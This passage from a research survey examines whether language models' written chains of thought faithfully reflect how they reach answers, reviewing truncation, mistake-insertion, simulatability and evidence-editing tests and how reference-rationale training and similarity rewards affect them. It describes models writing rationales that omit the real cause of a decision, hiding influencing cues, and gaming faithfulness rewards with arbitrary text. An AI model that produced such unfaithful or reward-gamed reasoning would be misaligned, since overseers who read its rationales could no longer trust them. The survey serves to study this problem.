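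Training with a similarity reward also complicates hint tests. Ordinary reference rationales do not mention planted hints, so mentioning one makes a model's rationale less similar to the reference. Training could therefore make the model less likely to disclose hints without changing how it solves ordinary problems.

### Cutting and corrupting the rationale

Editing the rationale tests more directly whether the answer causally depends on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed.

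For each test, they calculated the share of answers that changed at each point in the chain, then averaged those shares. A score of 0 means the answer never changed. The table shows half of the tasks.

| Task | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale | Cutting score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
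| Mixed subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer however its reasoning was changed. On algebra, its answers depended much more on the reasoning. On the logic questions, editing the rationale often changed the answer, even though having a rationale barely improved accuracy.

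Lanham and colleagues used two further tests to check for hidden reasoning. The model did no better with rows of dots in place of the rationale than when it answered immediately, so extra tokens alone did not explain the rationale's benefit. Rewording the rationale left accuracy almost unchanged, so its exact wording probably did not contain hidden information that helped the model.

These results describe a model from 2023, but in 2026 Boppana and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks in large reasoning models. Researchers now also use edits to score causal importance (how much an answer depends on the rationale) and sufficiency (whether the rationale is enough to produce the answer).

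A model's ability can distort these scores. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined a simple version that counts how often a model gives the same answer with and without a rationale. Weak models often gave the same answer only because they favored one letter, such as A. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options and measured how often each model still picked the same letter:

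corrected score = share of answers unchanged by the rationale / share of letters unchanged by shuffling.

Before the correction, the score was almost unrelated to accuracy (R² = 0.025). After it, accuracy accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the score (R² = 0.74), and more accurate models appeared less faithful. The score may still correctly measure how much a model depends on the text, since a capable model often does not need to write anything down. But needing the text less does not mean that the text describes the model's computation less accurately.

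This is a serious problem for studies of training, since a model's answers may depend less on its rationales simply because training has made the problems easier. A fairer comparison would use problems that the model cannot solve without a rationale before or after training.

Inserted mistakes can also mislead when a capable model corrects them. If a line is edited to read 4 × 12 = 58, the model may detect the error and still answer 18. It would then look like model B, even though it read and checked the line. This could help explain why the largest model in Garcia's study almost never followed a wrong final line.

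Angdembay and colleagues compared several measures with human judgments. They used FaithCoT-Bench, which contains about 1,300 chains of thought that people labeled as faithful or unfaithful. One measure removes each of the T steps in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability:

step-removal score = (1/T) × sum over steps of |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps but one)|.

A high score on each measure is supposed to indicate faithfulness. The table reports AUROC, the chance that a measure gives a random faithful rationale a higher score than a random unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures cover the 633 rationales that had scores on every measure.

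| Measure | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Language model asked to spot unfaithfulness | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Calling every wrong answer unfaithful | 0.70 | n/a | n/a |

The step-removal score did worse than guessing. When answers were correct, it tended to give higher faithfulness scores to the rationales that people had judged unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can reconstruct a missing step if it has really solved the problem, so removing one has little effect. Removing a step may have more effect when the rationale was written to justify a particular answer.

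None of the automatic metrics tested, including step removal, clearly beat guessing when the answer was wrong. Those are the cases where the metrics are most needed, because 69% of the rationales that people labeled unfaithful came with wrong answers. The language-model judge did better, but it was also less reliable when the answer was wrong.

However, people assigned the human labels largely by reading explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn against, and they may have known which answers were right. The labels are therefore not a direct record of what the models computed. Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal when they used planted hints instead of human labels. But the rationales that counted as genuine in that test came from problems the models had already solved without a hint, so removing steps would naturally have had less effect. The results show that dependence on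 the text can conflict with people's judgments of faithfulness, but they do not establish that those judgments are right.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

A good account of how a model decides should help us predict what it will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a common way to test this. A predictor, often another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question. It predicts the model's answer to the altered version, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The test scores the explanation by how much it improves the predictions.

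Earlier versions asked the predictor for the model's answer to the original question, which an explanation can simply give away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, introduced a correction for this. They first checked whether the predictor could identify the answer from the explanation alone. If it could, the explanation "leaked". They measured the improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then gave the two groups equal weight:

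corrected score = (improvement when leaking + improvement when not leaking) / 2.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the predictor's accuracy by 30 percentage points, while the other 20 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 22 points, but the corrected score is 10.

Hase and colleagues tested several models on the sentence pairs from Camburu and colleagues' dataset. Two models' explanations resembled the human references about equally, with BLEU scores of 19.5 and 20.9, but their corrected scores were −15.8 and 6.7. The first model's explanations made its behavior harder to predict, which its BLEU score barely reflected.

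Crowd workers' quality ratings did no better, as they had little relationship with the corrected score for individual explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

Mayne and colleagues brought this approach to much newer models. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no judgments such as whether a patient has heart disease. They took altered questions from real records that differed in at most two details. The predictor knew the model's original answer in both rounds, so repeating it in the explanation could not help. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

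normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Explanations also misled all five predictors in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a principle of not intervening as its reason. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

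Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than another model's in every family, which is some evidence that they contain information about the model itself. But the other model's explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so a model that imitated a sensible reference could do well on this test without describing its own computation. The difference between the two columns is more useful for detecting faithfulness than the total gain.

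Results on open-ended questions are less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined models' explanations of their own mistakes and unusual behavior. The original models' explanations did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, but these were often wrong.

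*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that the predictor can also skip the explanation and solve the altered question itself. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which uses such predictions in training, therefore tells the predictor not to assume that the model will answer correctly.

The problem is worse in mathematics. If the school buys 5 boxes of pencils instead of 4, models A and B will both answer 30. A predictor can forecast this perfectly for either model without showing whether the model used its written steps. Prediction tests work best when models can reasonably disagree or make characteristic mistakes.

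### Why dependence is not description

Suppose a model judges loan applications and is biased against certain postcodes. When an application has one of those postcodes, the model writes "the applicant's income is too low" and then rejects the application because of that sentence. If we change the sentence to "the applicant's income is high enough", the model approves the loan. The decision depends completely on the rationale, but the rationale omits the postcode that led the model to write it.

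Editing a rationale shows how the model uses the text afterward, but not why the model wrote it. Zaman and Srivastava's indirect effects have the same limitation. If a hint leads a model to write an argument for option C, and the argument then leads it to choose C, the argument had a real effect, but someone reading it would still not know that the hint was responsible.

The model may also use the text in a way the text doesn't describe. The smaller models in Garcia's study did this when they copied a wrong last line, and Puduppully and colleagues' model that solved long problems after writing invalid traces may have done so too.

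Researchers have no agreed standard for settling such cases. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes existing measures as proxies, because researchers do not know the model's true reasoning, and questions whether people can judge faithfulness by reading a rationale. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) recommends using several measures together. Examining a model's activations can help, but so far not reliably. Angdembay and colleagues trained classifiers on activations to separate faithful from unfaithful rationales for wrong answers. They had some success with Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC 0.67) but found no clear signal in Qwen2.5 7B.

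### An experiment with two valid methods

One way around the problem is to train models to describe different methods and then check which method each one uses. The following design is only an illustration, and its results are predictions.

Start with two copies of the same model and train them on problems like the earlier one, in which the model takes 3 from 12 and doubles the result. Both copies get the same questions, the same reward for correct answers and the same similarity reward. Only the references differ:

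- **Subtract first:** "12 minus 3 is 9 and 9 times 2 is 18".
- **Multiply first:** "12 times 2 is 24 and 24 minus 6 is 18".

Both references are valid, have the same length and lead to the same answer. After training, each copy should describe the method in its references. The question is whether it also uses that method.

One test is whether a model makes more mistakes on new problems where the method it describes is harder, as it should if it really uses that method. For example, (1,003 − 998) × 47 is much easier if you subtract first, which leaves 5 × 47, than if you multiply first, which leaves 47,141 − 46,906. But for (1/3 − 1/4) × 12, multiplying first is easier because it leaves 4 − 3.

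| Test | Prediction if the method changes | Prediction if only the text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to its own references | High for both models | High for both models |
| Accuracy on ordinary problems | May rise for both | May rise for both |
| Problems that are easier by subtracting first | The multiply-first model makes more mistakes | Both make similar numbers of mistakes |
| Problems that are easier by multiplying first | The subtract-first model makes more mistakes | Both make similar numbers of mistakes |
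| Changing 9 to 8 in the subtract-first text, then letting the model continue | It answers 16 | It still answers 18 |
| Changing 24 to 23 in the multiply-first text, then letting the model continue | It answers 17 | It still answers 18 |
| Altering the model's internal value for 12 − 3, if researchers can find one | Changes the answer only in the subtract-first model | Has a similar effect in both models |

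The first two tests, which most training studies report, cannot distinguish the two views. The edits measure whether the answers depend on what is written, while the pattern of mistakes and the internal test give evidence about the method the model uses. If the edits changed the answers but both models made the same kinds of mistakes, the models would probably be using the written numbers but not producing them by the stated method.

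The experiment would need several training runs for each method, since two runs can differ by chance. It would also need a third copy of the model, trained only on correct answers, to show which method the model tends to use without references. It should include both easy and hard problems, since the model may not need its written rationale to solve the easy ones.

Arithmetic suits this design because we know which mistakes each method tends to produce. For chest X-rays, researchers would first have to find two valid ways of recognizing an enlarged heart and images on which one works better than the other.

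## What causal tests show after training on reference rationales

SFT on reference rationales can make a small model's answers depend more on what it writes. It can also make explanations fit the facts and the answer better without making the answer depend more on the evidence they cite. These findings rest mainly on two 2026 studies, one that cut rationales short and one that altered the evidence they cited. Neither trained a model with a similarity reward.

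### Measuring dependence by cutting the rationale

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on puzzles and measured how much their answers depended on the chain of thought. They kept only the first k tokens of a chain, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability of the answer it had given after the whole chain. Their score, causal importance, compares each of these probabilities with the probability after the whole chain:

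causal importance = average over k of JS(p after k tokens, p after the whole chain)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For probabilities p and q,

JS(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − [H(p) + H(q)] / 2,

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how uncertain an event with probability p is.

Suppose we cut two reasoning chains at four points. The model's answer was fixed before it started writing the first chain, but it worked out the answer while writing the second.

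| Part of the chain kept | Settled early: probability | Divergence | Worked out: probability | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| First half | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| First three quarters | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| All | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | | 0.21 |

Causal importance is 0 for the first chain and about 0.21 nats for the second. In the pencil problem, model B would produce the first pattern, and model A would produce something like the second.

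The score also depends on when the decisive step comes. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.09, while 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.28, even though a single step settles the answer in both cases. A model that only copied a number from the last line of its working, as Garcia's small models did, would also score high. A high score therefore shows only that some part of the text mattered, though a score near zero is good evidence that the model didn't need the text.

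The second measure, sufficiency, is whether the rationale contains enough information to reach an answer. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the rationale and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. In the pencil problem, "4 × 12 = 48 and then 48 − 30" would pass, because a reader can finish the calculation without the question. "Multiply the boxes by the pencils in each and subtract those handed out" would fail, because the numbers appear only in the question.

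Sufficiency depends only on the text, so it is closer to a test of clarity than of faithfulness. Yu and colleagues also call it permissive, because a rationale can pass with some steps missing.

### When the task does not need written steps

In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles. They chose tasks that the model could already solve some of the time and ran GRPO on each task with an outcome reward and no reference rationales.

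Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning chain barely changed the answer. When the task was to rotate, mirror and crop a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. A Llama model of similar size, trained on the number-placement puzzle futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

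To test whether the reasoning helped, Yu and colleagues trained another set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both causal importance and sufficiency ended below 0.15, the models that wrote rationales were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the models that answered immediately. On the other tasks, writing a rationale raised accuracy by 18 points.

This fits the earlier argument that training favors using written steps only when a problem is too hard for the model to solve internally. On easier problems, good and bad rationales lead to correct answers equally often, so an outcome reward does not favor the good ones.

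The results for harder mathematics fit this explanation. On the hardest problems in a standard set of competition questions, training with an outcome reward raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the ReasoningGym tasks, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Across all 40 tasks, however, gains in accuracy were only weakly correlated with changes in causal importance (rank correlation 0.17, which could be chance).

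Greater dependence did not guarantee sound reasoning. In one published example from the mathematics run, the task was to find the area between y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with the wrong corners, multiplied half its supposed base by its supposed height, and also got 4.5, so an outcome reward would have fully reinforced the flawed rationale.

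Larger models may write clearer rationales without relying on them more. With a 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally improved during training, but causal importance still ended close to zero on some tasks. A reader would see the rationales improve and might wrongly assume that the model had started to rely on them.

### What a few reference traces change

Yu and colleagues tested whether reference rationales could restore the connection. They picked eight tasks on which causal importance and sufficiency had been close to zero, including small sudokus, counting the 1s in a binary number, and problems from the board game Go. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the reference rationales as step-by-step solutions, and was told to explain each one as a teacher would to a student. It was not given the answers, so these references were not label-conditioned.

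Before running GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on the reasoning from between 2 and 512 of these traces. They left out the final answers so that the model would learn a way of working instead of the answers. The table gives approximate scores at the end of GRPO.

| Reference traces used in SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
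| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved. It levelled off at about 30% without SFT, while the runs with more traces finished between roughly 50% and 63%. On the grid task, the model now wrote out the grid after each operation.

Sufficiency and causal importance both rose, and they continued to rise during GRPO, after the model had stopped training on references. This is the best evidence so far that imitating references can do more than change how a rationale reads. If the model had learned only to print steps like o3-mini's while still choosing its answers in advance, sufficiency would have risen but causal importance would have stayed near zero.

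The result also shows that written rationales can help on these tasks, since better ones raised accuracy by at least 20 points. Training the model to answer immediately had worked about as well as training it to reason, but that comparison showed only that the model's own vague rationales didn't help, not that rationales were unnecessary.

Two examples cannot teach a model much about sudoku or Go, so when there were this few references, they probably worked by getting the model to write explicit steps. GRPO could then reinforce the steps that led to correct answers. Misra and colleagues found a similar effect on accuracy, where even eight examples with false arithmetic gave GRPO a useful layout to build on.

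It is also unclear how much the content of the references mattered, because Yu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on traces from the wrong puzzles. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with mazes. Such a model might have become more dependent on its text too, even though the written steps would not have described the solution. The dependence would then have come from the format, or from having more tokens over which to compute.

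The choice of tasks also favored a large effect, because on all eight the model's answers initially depended very little on its working. On tasks where a model already uses its working, references might add little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, describes earlier work in which SFT affected the faithfulness of small models more than that of large ones, so the result may also be weaker in larger models.

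### Rewarding dependence directly

References are not the only way to increase dependence. Yu and colleagues also added one of their two measures to the outcome reward during GRPO, with no SFT:

reward = outcome reward + causal importance, or

reward = outcome reward + sufficiency.

To save computation, they cut each chain at only ten points when calculating causal importance for the reward. Each reward raised the measure it targeted and generally the other as well. Final accuracy stayed close to that of GRPO with the outcome reward alone, although the model learned more slowly at first. They confirmed the accuracy result with three more runs using the causal importance reward but lacked the resources to repeat the sufficiency runs.

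A model could raise its sufficiency score just by repeating the question in its rationale, because the verifier would then have the question in both conditions. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question before scoring. The gains remained, so repetition did not account for all of them.

Rewards for causal importance and sufficiency do not provide information about how to solve a task, and adding either one did not reliably help when the model started with almost no correct answers. Reference traces, however, can show the model a method it would not have found by itself.

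The published samples also show that high scores can accompany very poor reasoning. One puzzle is to find how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A model trained with the causal importance reward wrote two lists of about twenty apparently arbitrary numbers, such as 992, 210 and 689, then answered 557. A model trained with the sufficiency reward calculated that a string needed 10 swaps, then answered −1.

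A rationale like the first could easily have high causal importance. Nobody could predict 557 from the question, so that answer becomes likely only after the model has written it in the rationale. Yu and colleagues added the measure to the outcome reward, so a wrong answer could still earn credit for depending on its rationale.

In *CRoS*, a separate group (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried both measures as rewards with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. They gave the extra reward only to correct answers. They trained the model on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on new examples of those and on five other kinds.

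| Training | Accuracy on the same kinds | Accuracy on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| Outcome reward | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Outcome and causal importance | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| Outcome and sufficiency | 31.0% | 43.8% |

The causal importance reward did little harm on familiar puzzles but left the model less accurate on unfamiliar ones than before training. With 500 unfamiliar problems, the two-point gain from the sufficiency reward could be due to chance, but the loss from the causal importance reward is less likely to be. Yu, Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to truncation. Cutting a reasoning chain short removes information, so a model can score well by being sensitive to missing information instead of reasoning through its steps. They report that training on such measures led to less informative rationales with less self-correction.

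The same objection applies, less strongly, to using causal importance as a measure after SFT. Training on o3-mini's traces did not reward a higher score, so it did not push the models to delay the decisive step or hold back information until the end. But their rationales did become more detailed, and cutting a detailed rationale removes more information.

### When the cited evidence does not decide the answer

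Cutting a rationale cannot show whether its stated reasons are the real reasons for the answer, as the biased loan model illustrated. Lee and colleagues came closer to testing this by changing the evidence a rationale cited.

They gave four small vision-language models an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and asked whether the image conveyed the message persuasively. They compared three versions of each model, all of which wrote a rationale before answering yes or no:

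- The untrained version received only instructions to consider the question before answering.
- The answer-only version used GRPO with a reward for the correct answer, and training adjusted only the answer token. Nothing directly rewarded or penalized the rationale.
- The rationale-trained version used SFT on label-conditioned rationales from a larger model in the same family, followed by the correct answer.

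Lee and colleagues measured what they call faithfulness in three ways. One, groundedness, is the share of rationales whose main claims match the image, according to GPT-6 Astra. Another, consistency, is the share that support the model's answer, according to GPT-5. Both can be measured without knowing how the model reached its answer.

Sensitivity does involve running the model again. GPT-5 turned each rationale into an instruction to weaken the evidence it cited, and an image editor carried out the instruction. Lee and colleagues then calculated

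change in confidence = log P(answer | original image) − log P(answer | edited image).

A rationale counts as sensitive if the change is positive, meaning the model became less confident in its original answer. The table gives averages over the four models and five training runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on persuasive images and accuracy on unpersuasive ones, so guessing would give 50%. The averages for balanced accuracy and irrelevant edits come from the scores published for each model.

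| Measure | Untrained | Answer-only GRPO | SFT on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 56.5% | 65.8% | 74.5% |
| Groundedness | 61.5% | 67.6% | 79.3% |
| Consistency | 90.3% | 91.8% | 99.1% |
| Sensitivity to cited evidence | 75.1% | 59.2% | 65.7% |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant edits | 54.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Training on rationales produced the best accuracy, groundedness and consistency, but average sensitivity fell by more than 9 points from the untrained models. The drop was larger with answer-only GRPO. Results varied by model, with sensitivity falling from 79.5% to 57.2% in LLaVA but rising from 63.4% to 69.3% in Gemma.

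The drop in sensitivity may be smaller than it looks. The last row of the table shows a control in which the editor made a visible change meant not to affect how persuasive the image was. The untrained models also reacted more to these edits than the trained models did. Subtracting the reaction to the control edits leaves 20.7 points for the untrained models, 13.0 for answer-only GRPO and 19.0 for SFT on rationales. Subtracting the reaction to a second control, which used random edits, leaves 21.7, 21.5 and 18.4 points, respectively.

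By this rough adjustment, the cited evidence influenced the models' decisions about as much after SFT on rationales as it did before. Their descriptions of the image did become more accurate, with groundedness rising by almost 18 points.

Lee and colleagues suggest this happened because they had asked the larger models to mention many kinds of evidence, including points against the correct answer, so the references contained both decisive and minor details. A student that learned to write this way would cite more details that made no difference to its own answer. Weakening the evidence cited in the references reduced the larger models' confidence 74.5% of the time, compared with 53.5% for irrelevant edits, so the references were not arbitrary. But the same evidence may not affect the student's answer.

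One published example shows a successful case. For the message "Use an exercise ball to balance your body", the image contrasts a gray figure on a chair with a colorful, anatomically detailed figure on a ball. The rationale-trained model cited the detailed figure to support answering yes. When the editor replaced that figure with an ordinary person and kept the ball, the model changed its answer to no. The other two versions of the model had cited the contrast between the chair and the ball, but their answers did not change when the editor removed it.

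### What consistent rationales can hide

A consistency score of 99.1% does not establish that the models follow their own reasoning. The references came from teachers who already knew the answer and had to defend it. Some of the published rationales from the trained models also start from a settled answer, with phrases such as "The image fails to". Once a model has written that, it can answer no without using any of the reasons that follow.

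The decision may therefore happen as the model writes the opening words. If so, changing "fails" to "succeeds" would probably reverse the answer, while changing the reasons might not affect it. Causal importance would detect this pattern, because the answer would become highly probable after the first few words and remain so. Lee and colleagues did not cut or edit the rationales, and they state that their measures cannot show that a decision relies on the stated reasons.

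Inconsistency between rationale and answer is more informative. In one set of results, 21 rationales from the answer-only model contradicted its answer, and 17 of those answers were correct. In one case, the model argued that an image was persuasive because it showed a hazard near a gas stove, then correctly answered no. A rationale that supports the opposite answer can hardly be an accurate account of why the model answered as it did. SFT on rationales removed nearly all of these contradictions, which may reflect better reasoning or may just remove a visible sign of unfaithfulness.

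It also made wrong answers look more convincing. Lee and colleagues counted a rationale as valid if it was both grounded and consistent. Averaged over the four models, the share of valid rationales changed as follows:

| Answers | Untrained | SFT on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58% | 79% |
| Incorrect | 51% | 77% |

After training, a valid rationale gave almost no indication of whether the answer was right. This would be a serious problem for anyone who checks answers by reading explanations. McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Transparent Reasoning* that explanations that misrepresent the basis of a prediction are especially harmful in healthcare.

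Persuasiveness is partly a matter of taste, so some of the "incorrect" answers may be reasonable. Lee and colleagues tested two of the models on images that had split human raters evenly. The trained Qwen model's rationales were grounded (87.2%) and consistent (98.0%) about as often as on clearer images, but its sensitivity fell from 74.6% to 51.9%, close to what irrelevant edits produce. The evidence it cited therefore no longer seemed to influence its decisions. This result comes from a single training run, but the other Gemma and Qwen versions also became less sensitive on the divided images.

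The image task may not need a written rationale. SFT on the answers alone gave an average balanced accuracy of 73.3%, about one point below SFT on rationales. When Lee and colleagues asked these answer-trained models to write a rationale first, their accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points. Training on rationales mostly prevented that loss. This is useful for anyone who needs explanations, but it gives little reason to think that the models solve the task by writing them.

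This could explain why the two studies' results differ. On Yu and colleagues' puzzles, good written steps supplied intermediate results that the model could not easily produce otherwise. A vision-language model can use the whole image when it answers, so a sentence about the image adds little. The studies also measured different things, so they don't strictly conflict.

### Other evidence on imitation and dependence

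Researchers had already tried to train models to rely on their rationales. In 2024, Paul and colleagues treated the rationale as a possible causal link between question and answer. They developed FRODO, which Pappone and colleagues describe as a framework for training models whose reasoning "genuinely supports their answers". Their test replaces a model's rationale with one that argues for a different answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer. This test has the same limitation as truncation.

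A comparison of existing models also suggests that imitation makes models depend more on their chains of thought. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) examined tasks that involve looser reasoning than mathematics. It found that distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's reasoning, relied heavily on their chains of thought, while ordinary instruction-tuned models and other reasoning models often used theirs to justify an answer after the fact.

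That agrees with Yu and colleagues' results for SFT, on different tasks. But the comparison used finished models that differed in more than whether they had imitated a teacher, so it cannot isolate the effect of the traces. The same paper also found that a chain of thought could steer a model's answer without faithfully reflecting its reasoning. A model's answers can therefore depend more on its rationale after distillation even if that rationale is misleading.

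Outcome rewards look better on tests of whether models describe what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used seven kinds of misleading cue and found that reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than non-reasoning models did. Yu and colleagues, however, found that outcome rewards often reduced dependence on the rationale. These findings are compatible because a model may describe a cue that affected its answer without the effect having passed through its written steps. According to the 2025 review, differences in tests and models may lead to contradictory conclusions about training and faithfulness.

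### How far this applies to similarity rewards

Deng, Gulluk, Pappone, Sinha and their colleagues ran no causal tests on the models they trained for similarity to reference rationales, so any conclusion about those models has to come from studies of other training methods.

Yu and colleagues' combination of SFT and GRPO is the closest parallel to training with a similarity reward. The reference traces shaped the reasoning, and the outcome reward then reinforced whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Most similarity rewards are also combined with a reward for the correct answer. If getting a model to write explicit steps is enough for GRPO to then train it to use them well, a similarity reward could make the model's answers depend more on its written steps in the same way.

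There is reason to expect a weaker effect from rewarding similarity, because SFT directly penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the correct digit, while an embedding may barely change when one number replaces another. A model trained for similarity could therefore learn to write steps with the right form but unreliable numbers. The reward for correct answers could then favor a model that ignores those numbers, as it favored model B.

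Similarity rewards also have to work with text that the model already produces. If every attempt is a vague plan, all may be about equally far from the reference, and GRPO has little to reinforce. SFT avoids this by showing the model the steps directly. Gulluk and Gevaert, and Pappone and colleagues, ran SFT before adding their similarity rewards, so their models may have gained most of any extra dependence during SFT.

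In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the pressure to resemble the references ended when GRPO began, whereas a similarity reward keeps that pressure on throughout training. With an outcome reward alone, rationales that the model did not need often became vague or empty, so readers could at least see not to rely on them. A similarity reward would remove that sign by keeping the rationales detailed.

In an additional experiment, Chua and Evans found evidence that using reward models, which score the text of a response, makes models less likely to report the cues that influenced them. A similarity reward might have the same effect, but the size of the effect may differ because a similarity reward compares the text with a particular reference.

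The type of task is probably the best guide to what a causal test would find. Deng and colleagues used competition mathematics, which resembles the problems on which causal importance rose even without references. Their models may well use the steps they write, although they compute part of each step in an unscored monologue. Gulluk, Sinha and their colleagues used medical images and charts, which are more like Lee and colleagues' task because a model can often answer from the image. Consistent with this, Sinha and colleagues found that answers improved while the written data tables got worse.

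A small addition to existing experiments would test this. Gulluk and Gevaert trained two models that differ only in whether the reward included similarity. Cutting both models' rationales at ten points, as Yu and colleagues did for their reward, would show whether the similarity term made the answers depend more on the text. Altering the image findings cited in each rationale would then test whether those findings had influenced the diagnosis.

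## Whether other rewards on reasoning do better

A similarity reward scores how closely a model's reasoning resembles a reference. Other rewards score whether the reasoning names the right facts or has correct steps. A few score whether it affects the answer or reveals what affected the answer. Only these few are designed to improve faithfulness, and they have the best evidence of doing so, although the gains are narrow and some come with side effects.

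### Matching facts and reasons instead of wording

In the 12-minus-3 problem, word-overlap rewards penalized a correct solution for its phrasing. A reward that checks content should avoid this. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* tested such a reward on medical questions. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. Each multiple-choice question came from a chain of these links, so the researchers could reward a rationale for mentioning the entities in that chain.

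The paper concludes that this path reward teaches reasoning better than rewarding Jaccard similarity to a reference trace, which it says encourages mimicry. Its direct comparison only partly supports that conclusion. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model after GRPO without SFT. The model scored 64.98% before training, and every run rewarded correct answers.

| Training questions | Correct answers only | With path reward | With Jaccard similarity |
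|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.36% | 67.51% | 68.03% |
| 10,000 | 67.56% | 64.24% | 65.74% |
| 24,660 | 70.18% | 68.41% | 65.77% |

Jaccard similarity did better than the path reward on the two smaller training sets and worse on the largest. Both rewards did worse than rewarding correct answers alone.

The path reward looked more useful after SFT. SFT alone gave 70.86%, and adding GRPO with a reward for correct answers and a heavy penalty for wrong ones raised this to 79.54%. Adding the path reward as well raised it to 82.20%. But when the researchers combined the path reward with an ordinary answer reward, accuracy fell to 68.03%, about 11 points lower than with either reward alone. They did not test Jaccard similarity with only an answer reward after SFT, so the best result does not show that matching paths works better than matching text.

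With a 14-billion-parameter model, the complete method reached 83.62% accuracy, compared with 75.95% for SFT alone. The gain was largest, at 11.1 points, on questions with five links, although the training questions had at most three. This is a useful result on unfamiliar problems, but in the smaller model most of the improvement came from the answer reward.

These experiments measured accuracy, and one published response shows that the path may be barely related to the reasoning. The question is about a 17-year-old with bone cancer who may need treatment to build muscle. The path runs through brain tumors and the drug hydroxycarbamide, which the question does not involve. The response omits both and selects the option about contraception because some anabolic steroids can cause birth defects. It also contains the false statement that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age". The path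 reward would deduct credit for the two missing entities but not for the false statement.

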